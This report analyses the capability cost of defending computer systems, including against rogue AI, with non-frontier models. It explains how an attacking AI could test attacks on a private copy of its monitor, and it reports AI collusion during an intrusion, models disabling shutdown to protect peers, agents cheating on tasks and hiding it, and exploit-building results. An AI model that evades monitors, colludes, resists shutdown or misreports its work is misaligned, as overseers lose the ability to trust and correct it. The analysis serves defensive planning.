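# The capability cost of defending with non-frontier AI models

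## Why defend with anything but the strongest model

Companies and governments now use AI models to defend computer systems. The models search code for flaws, read network logs for signs of an intruder and help engineers contain attacks. A defender with a free choice will usually pick a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at the time. That is a sensible default against human criminals, but less obviously so when the attacker is an AI system, possibly the same model that guards the network.

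A rogue AI system acts against the wishes of its developer and of those responsible for it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined whether AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

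Developers run their newest models privately before release, so the best model that any developer has running (the internal frontier) can be ahead of the best model that outsiders can use (the public frontier). If a rogue system starts inside a developer, its monitor may well be the same model or a closely related one, because that is the best model the developer has. Outside defenders may have nothing as strong.

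### How a shared flaw could blind the defence

When the attacker and monitor are copies of one model, nearly every flaw is a shared flaw, meaning a weakness that makes both fail on the same cases. The attacker can exploit this without special insight if it has some computing power of its own. It can run a private copy of the monitor, try many versions of an attack on it, and launch only a version that raised no alarm. Extra copies of the monitor add little, since they tend to miss what the first one missed.

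In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions, including their own. In a test on code patches, ratings that a model gave in a fresh conversation scored 0.99 at separating working patches from broken ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the model rated a patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, the score fell to 0.89. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Using a fresh conversation is an easy fix that removes most of the problem, and telling a model that it wrote the patch has little effect by itself. The finding is therefore only a weak reason to bring in a different model, though it is a good reason not to let an agent grade its own work as it goes.

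A second problem is harder to fix that way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge can't detect an error that it shares. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

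A monitor might also deliberately help the AI it is monitoring. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion between AI systems gets harder as they become more numerous, more different from one another and more restricted in what they can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 during which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it. The standard objection to Drexler is that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate whenever they all gain from it, however different they are. If that is right, difference alone will not prevent collusion, and it helps if some of the monitors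 are too limited to work out such a bargain. Holden Karnofsky similarly suggests in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* that deliberately limited systems, which are less useful but also less dangerous, could be part of a system of checks and balances.

The proposed remedy is a defensive portfolio, a set of different models that a defender uses together to find flaws, watch systems and respond to attacks. One working example is the bug-finding system in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). It uses a top model for the heaviest reasoning, cheaper distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) for high-volume checking, and a second top model as an independent counterpoint. When one agent flags a piece of code and another cannot refute the finding, the system treats it as more credible. The system found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had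 planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. That result comes from the whole pipeline of more than 100 specialised agents, so it does not measure how much the mixture of models contributed.

### The older argument about software

The case for a portfolio closely follows one that security researchers made about operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for a trade association critical of Microsoft, argued that the dominance of Windows was itself a danger to society. Windows then made up 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly from machine to machine because their authors hardly had to guess what the next machine would be running. The report called this cascade failure.

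The paper's central distinction is between redundancy and diversification. Redundancy, such as a hospital's spare generator, protects against random breakdowns. Spare computers that share a vulnerability don't protect against an attack that can reach all of them, so a defender also needs machines of different kinds. The paper called for governments to forbid any operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

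Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, still considered monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he thought the original analysis had left things out. Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity requires money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that nobody knows well. Two varieties of software are also "little better than one", whereas a potato crop draws its resilience from hundreds. The most serious problem is that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components.

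Other kinds of diversity require fewer resources. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its own code so that copies differed from one another. Geer felt vindicated by the change, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Schneier's objections all apply to AI models, and there is a further objection that most alternatives to the best model are worse at the job. Neither side had much reason to raise this in 2003, because the dispute over Windows was about the price of running a second system and nobody assumed the alternatives were worse.

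### How different the models really are

Evidence suggests that frontier models from rival companies are less different than one might expect, which limits how much a defender can avoid that problem by pairing them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies.

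It is unclear whether a shared developer or higher accuracy matters more. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the agreement, and a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added more than five. On the second, a shared developer added about seven points and the same rise in accuracy added about one. Such figures are also hard to interpret because the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on the baseline they choose, and hard questions are by their nature the ones that many models get wrong (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026).

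Other tests support the leaderboard results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The proposed causes are overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback, and a common basic architecture. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more troubling for a defender because it concerns conduct as well as knowledge. Eight models from six developers, including open-weight ones, all took unrequested steps to protect another AI model, such as disabling shutdown processes and deliberately putting errors in their answers. Using a monitor from a different company doesn't protect against this behavior if the monitor's own model family shares it.

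If accuracy makes models more alike, some of the diversity that a defender wants is available only from weaker models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that when many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule, each may seem to gain while the group does worse than it would with noisier but independent judgements. Accepting weaker models in exchange for independence can therefore be worthwhile, but whether it is in defence depends on how much weaker those models are.

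### Three sources of alternatives

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several practical advantages for defenders. They can host the model privately so that no data returns to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it to stay the same, since the provider cannot alter or withdraw it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 intrusion, the safety filters of hosted frontier models blocked the company's forensic work, so its engineers used an open-weight model instead. However, a rogue system can also download an open-weight model that is used as a monitor and practise evading it.

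Older frontier models have a known track record. Users and testers have had months or years to discover where such a model fails, and a defender can plan around failures that are already public. A rogue system that came into existence after the model was trained also cannot have tampered with its training. However, it is doubtful that an older model differs much from the newest one if both come from the same developer, given what Kim and colleagues found about models from one company. If the older model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the parameters private, the developer can also retire it.

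Second-tier models are closed models that are not the strongest available. They include a leading developer's cheaper models and the best model of a developer that trails. The cheaper models save money but may be derived directly from the stronger one. A trailing developer's model has an independent owner, with its own staff, servers and legal position. That independence matters if the rogue system is inside the leading developer, or if the leading developer's products suddenly become unavailable. The second happened in 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then later revoked the controls. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* discusses the episode.

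### Capability cost, and the difference between adding and replacing

Capability cost is what a defender loses by using a model weaker than the best: missed attacks, extra money spent to compensate, and delay. A defender can partly trade one of these for another. Suppose a weaker model needs ten attempts to find a flaw that the best model finds in one. The defender can spend more money to run the attempts in parallel, or run them in sequence and accept a delay in which an attacker may find the flaw first. If the weaker model wouldn't find the flaw in any number of attempts, the defender will miss the attack unless they add something else, such as better tools or human experts.

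Defending with a portfolio of models can even save money. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company Aisle, says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that its mixture of proprietary models and specially tuned open ones hunts for bugs at a fraction of the cost of brute-force approaches with frontier models. Fort is describing his own company's product, but weaker models do generally cost less to run.

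The effect of using a weaker model depends largely on whether it runs alongside the best one or replaces it. If both run, the defender keeps everything the best model would have caught and gains whatever else the weaker model catches. The downside is mostly the money spent on extra computing and on staff hours lost to false alarms. Replacing the best model removes protection against every attack that only the best model would have caught.

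It is easy to add a weaker model and accidentally let it replace the stronger one. Adding it is safe only if it can raise alarms but not cancel them. In a pipeline like Microsoft's, where one agent tries to refute another's findings, a weak refuter could cause the system to dismiss a real flaw, and in that case its judgement has replaced the stronger model's. Schneier's warning about mixed networks also applies, because every added model that can read sensitive data or act on the network gives an attacker another component to deceive. A defender therefore has reason to give the weaker models as little access as their work allows.

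Defenders also cannot always add other models to the strongest one, because the strongest may be unavailable. A provider may refuse the work, a government may restrict the model, or the model may exist only inside the company that built it. The obstacle is more basic in the rogue case, because investigators who suspect the strongest model have good reason to take its copies off the defence until they know more. The other models in the portfolio then have to replace the strongest model instead of supplementing it.

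## How far the alternatives trail in general ability

Tests of general ability give a first idea of how much weaker the alternatives are than the strongest model. They cover mathematics, science, programming and office work rather than defence, but results exist for hundreds of models.

Analysts describe the shortfall in two ways. The capability gap is the difference in score between two models on the same date. The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the weaker model's current level. Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the public frontier, and further behind on tests with secret questions.

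### Putting different tests on one scale

Testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). A benchmark that was hard in 2024 may now be too easy to tell good models apart, so testers replace it, and the older models never get a score on the replacement. To compare models anyway, analysts combine results from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score.

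One way to build an index is item response theory, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains in an appendix. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The theory comes from human exams. It gives each student one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and picks the numbers that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. Here AI models take the place of students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

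p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones.

Under the formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on any given task therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities.

Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, model B has taken only test 2, and all tasks within a test are equally hard. On test 2, A solves half the tasks and B solves three quarters. A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1, so B's odds are three times as good. If A solved 80% of test 1, which is odds of 4 to 1, then B should have odds of 12 to 1 there and solve about 92%. This puts B on the same scale as every model that took test 1. CAISI did this for 35 models and 15 benchmarks at once. The method works as long as enough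 models have taken more than one test to link the tests together.

CAISI reports the results on a scale that works like chess Elo ratings. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, and a 100-point lead multiplies them by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to results from many benchmarks. ECI points have no natural unit, so they are easiest to interpret by comparing familiar models. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

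Scores also shift as new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November it was at 169. Epoch AI now also calculates how likely one model is to be better than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so their order is unsettled. A defender should treat models one or two points apart as tied.

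An overall score also averages over different skills. Lee scored GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points below it on software engineering (164 to 167). The software engineering index is the better guide for a defender who mainly wants a model to review code.

### From a score to a lag

Once every model has a score, the analyst finds the first closed model to reach the weaker model's score. The lag is the time between the date that closed model became available and the date the weaker model did.

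In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using another index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337, and its weights became public on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier.

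That figure started to grow the next day. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag always drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows by one day each day until the next one, so it is lowest on release. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 60 days and was always 60 days behind on arrival, a defender would on average be using a model 90 days behind.

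Because the scores are uncertain, anyone measuring the lag must also decide how close a weaker model has to come to count as having caught up. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted statistical ties as catching up. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

### Estimates for open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that both groups had reached, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open-weight one. The average gap on a given date was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

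In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different procedure and found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on its index, with an interval of 7 to 11, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and searched for the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. It drew random samples from its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

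The 5% rule is generous to the weaker model. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six on the same data. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release the previous November. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it was released and more than six by the end of May. The stricter rule seems more suitable for a defender, who needs the model to be as good as the older one, because the 5% rule can count a model as having caught up when it is probably still worse.

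Two other estimates also come to about six months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, averaged scores on the firm's own set of newer agent tests, including software engineering and web research. It found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months and that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. These figures measure how long particular closed models kept their lead, so they are closer to a lag on release than to a daily average.

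Raschka's 93 days is the most recent figure and lower than most of the others. It depends on one strong release and applies only to defenders willing to use it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, which put it 177 days behind on 3 December. A government agency or contractor that cannot use Chinese models therefore faces nearly twice the lag.

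A short lag in time can still mean a large gap in ability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about eight ECI points and more than eight months apart. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 ten weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1, it is about eight points behind the frontier. The average open-weight leader in early 2026 was the same distance behind, but with a longer lag in days.

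All of these figures measure distance from the public frontier, and a rogue system inside a developer could be a stronger private model.

### Why secret tests show a larger lag

An analyst can also measure the lag one benchmark at a time rather than building an index. The analyst sets score thresholds at intervals of, say, five percentage points, then counts the days between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of them 130 days later. Raschka's index also gives a lag of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the two methods can agree closely.

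This method gave a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks in 2026, and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on close imitations, whereas testers keep the questions in a private one to themselves. The comparison required some judgement calls, since few benchmarks include every important model, and some of the private questions had leaked to the developers of closed models. Still, a lag nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks is hard to dismiss.

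CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on the choice of test. The table compares GLM-5.2 with three closed American models. Anthropic restricted one, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. CAISI switched off the outer safety filters on all three so that refusals would not lower their scores.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 97.8 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
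| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | public | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | public | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | private | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 |

On GPQA Diamond, the open-weight GLM-5.2 is 1.5 points behind Mythos Preview, within the margin of error, and slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, it is 38 points behind Mythos Preview and 19 behind Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only the first two rows would conclude that a defender loses no capability by using GLM-5.2.

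The gap looks small on the first tests partly because they are too easy. A model with a 400-point lead on the Elo scale has ten times the odds of success. On a test where the weaker model solves 50%, the stronger one solves 91%, a gap of 41 points. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 95%, the stronger one solves 99.5%, so the same lead produces a gap of less than five points.

But easiness doesn't account for everything. Converting the scores to odds should correct for it, since the ratio of two models' odds would be the same on every test if one kind of ability explained all the results. Mythos Preview's odds are about 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 times on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.6 times on PortBench. (The PortBench figure is rough, because the score is the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes.)

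The difference probably arises because developers have had time to train for the public tests, and because rewriting a whole program is a longer and less familiar job than answering a science question. Both reasons seem to matter, since the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, which also tests software work, is larger than on the science questions but smaller than on PortBench. Defence has more in common with PortBench, since an attacker tries to present the defender with something new.

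Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A defender who chooses an open-weight model based on its developer's announcement could get a considerably weaker model than expected.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's servers and run open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. This doesn't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two other tests. CAISI's scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai, and defenders who host a model themselves will have to find such settings too.

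The gap is probably wider still in everyday work. Kimi K3, from Moonshot, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the average of the tests Cloutier and colleagues ran, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic supplies with the model, but largely to benchmarks being a poor substitute for real tasks. This is one firm's opinion, but it is more believable because it goes against the firm's own test results.

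Based on the evidence as a whole, it is reasonable to plan for a lag of four to six months on tasks that resemble public tests and eight to ten months on unfamiliar ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag between those ranges, about seven months, on a furniture-assembly benchmark that tests visual and spatial reasoning.

### How the closed alternatives compare

Closed models are often a stronger substitute. They can be compared on one scale using the ECI scores Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. Each score has a wide margin of error (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6), so only the larger differences mean much.

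| Model | What it is | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's best | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's flagship | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's cheaper line | May 2026 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's flagship | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta's model | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's cheaper line | February 2026 | 152.6 |
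| Kimi K2.6 | best open-weight model | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's earlier flagship | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI's cheaper line | March 2026 | 148.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI's cheapest line | March 2026 | 146.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Alibaba's small model | February 2026 | 144.9 |

**Other companies' flagships** sacrifice the least ability. In spring 2026 the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were three to four points below OpenAI's best, while the leading open-weight model trailed by about twice as much. The order has changed since, but the field is still close. In October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). However, Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models also tend to share mistakes, so these substitutes may add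 the least diversity.

A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work on real tasks. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, rose to the top of the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither they nor the other four models tested met the staff standard.

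Eleven tasks is a small sample, and one research group's work covers only a small part of office work. A larger test, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a flagship's strengths can be uneven. It used 206 tasks from fields including cybersecurity, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. The ranking of the best closed models depends on the job, so a defender should test the candidates on its own work before relying on an index.

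**Cheaper models** from the leading developers vary widely in ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched Google's flagship of three months earlier and scored almost five points above the best open-weight model. GPT-5.4 mini scored seven points below the full GPT-5.4 and slightly below GPT-5, which was by then seven months old. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's second-tier model, for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, a second-tier model could handle much of a defender's routine work with little loss of ability. The loss would fall on the hardest cases, which are also where a capable rogue system would concentrate its effort.

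The lag of **previous generations** can be measured without a capability index, since a model that led the field nine months ago is nine months behind. A defender can choose how far back to go, trading ability for the longer track record and protection from tampering that an older model offers.

A defender can use an old closed model only until its developer retires it, and must then rebuild and retest any monitoring system that relied on it. The replacement will be a newer model and may have come out after the suspected rogue system, in which case it lacks the advantage that made the old one attractive. A defender could ask the developer to keep a retired model running, but this doesn't help when the developer's own systems are under suspicion. Only old open-weight models that the defender already has copies of are safe from withdrawal. These are weaker still, because open-weight models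 have usually been some months behind the frontier when released.

**Small models** that fit on consumer hardware are the weakest group. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The table is consistent with that. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on a high-end consumer card once compressed. It scored between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so it was roughly 10 to 14 months behind when it came out. Some of these scores come from public tests, so the true gap is probably larger. However, a defender can run such a model on many machines at once, including ones with no outside connection.

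### Honesty on tasks

The index scores measure whether a model can do a task, but a defender also needs to know whether the model did the work it reports. A model might report that it checked 500 log files when it read only 50, or switch off an alarm to produce a clean report. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the work the rule is supposed to measure.

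The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, includes results for 20 models on this behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

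The models differ far more in how often they cheat than in general ability. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and the second-tier Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often.

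This is another drawback of a portfolio, and the index scores don't reflect it. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a defender who adds other developers' models for diversity will often add less honest ones. Being weaker doesn't always seem to make a model cheat more, since Opus 5.5 cheats no more than the stronger Fable 5.2. The developer isn't a reliable guide either, because two of Google's models have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%.

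The low rates may not carry over to security work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by leaving the part of a network they were allowed to attack. An automated monitor read the record of each run, and because it can miss cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs each. These models are older than the ones Gray Swan ranked best, so the higher rates could reflect either the models or the type of task.

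When AISI asked the models afterwards, most did not acknowledge doing anything wrong. A defender therefore cannot judge a monitor's reliability by asking it, and has to plant known attacks or recheck a sample of its work. The capability cost of any substitute with a high cheating rate should include the money and staff time for those checks.

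## How far they trail in hacking ability

In 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan tested the leading open-weight models on cybersecurity, mostly by measuring how well they attack. On release, the best open-weight models have usually matched closed models four to seven months older. But some of them failed every attempt at the hardest step of an attack, which the leading closed models completed about half the time.

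### Why testers measure attack

Much defensive work requires an attacker's skills. To fix a flaw before anyone abuses it, an engineer has to find it, and the surest proof that a flaw is serious is a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai used its open-weight GLM-5.3 the same way and counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

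Attack is also easier to score than defense, because a program can check whether an exploit works. A monitor that looks for a quiet intruder among millions of ordinary log entries is much harder to score, because the result depends on the network, the intruder and how many false alarms the staff will tolerate.

The main problem with using attack scores is that attackers and defenders need different success rates. Succeeding once in ten tries is enough for an attacker to get in, but a defender with that rate lets nine attacks in ten through. Attack tests also rarely count the work of separating real findings from false ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper behind CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software flaws, where manual review of 759 crashes confirmed only nine new flaws. Attack scores are therefore a fair guide to how well a model finds flaws but a poor guide to how well it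 watches a network or writes a patch.

### Single tasks and long operations

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

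At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both matches held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. The narrow test had only eight expert tasks, though, so it could easily miss a gap on the hardest tasks.

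AISI then ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how far a model can get in an attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

Both open-weight models trailed by more in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for hacking even when it was new.

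AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, compared with 70 narrow tasks. The record of a run also doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A defender would want to know which, since better tools and note-keeping might fix the second problem but probably not the first. AISI adds that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate those models' ability slightly.

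Even so, a longer lag on longer work fits the PortBench results, where GLM-5.2 fell far behind at rewriting whole programs. Defence includes both short and long work. Judging whether one command looks malicious is a narrow task, and a model a few months old may do it nearly as well as the best. Tracing an intruder through 20 machines over several days is much more like the range.

### Failing at the hardest step

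Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how wide the gap can be at the top. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asks it to build the most powerful exploit it can from each. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, with 16 milestones per flaw. The easiest include making the program crash, and the hardest is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any code.

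Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of their ten runs.

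A model only a few months behind can fail completely like this because the frontier advances unevenly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 came out in June at about the level the frontier had reached in February, before those jumps. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, also a lag of four months, but measured its ExploitBench score at 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

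Average scores also hide failures on the hardest milestones. A score of 32% is about five of the 16 milestones per flaw, and a model can get those from the easier milestones without ever reaching the last one. A rough calculation suggests that Kimi K3 was especially weak at the last step. It failed all 41 tries, so its true success rate was at most about 7%, at 95% confidence. The leading models succeeded about 49% of the time, so their odds of success were at least 12 times Kimi K3's. Across all the milestones, Mythos Preview's odds were only about three times Kimi K3's. The two ratios are too far apart for a single kind of ability to explain both results.

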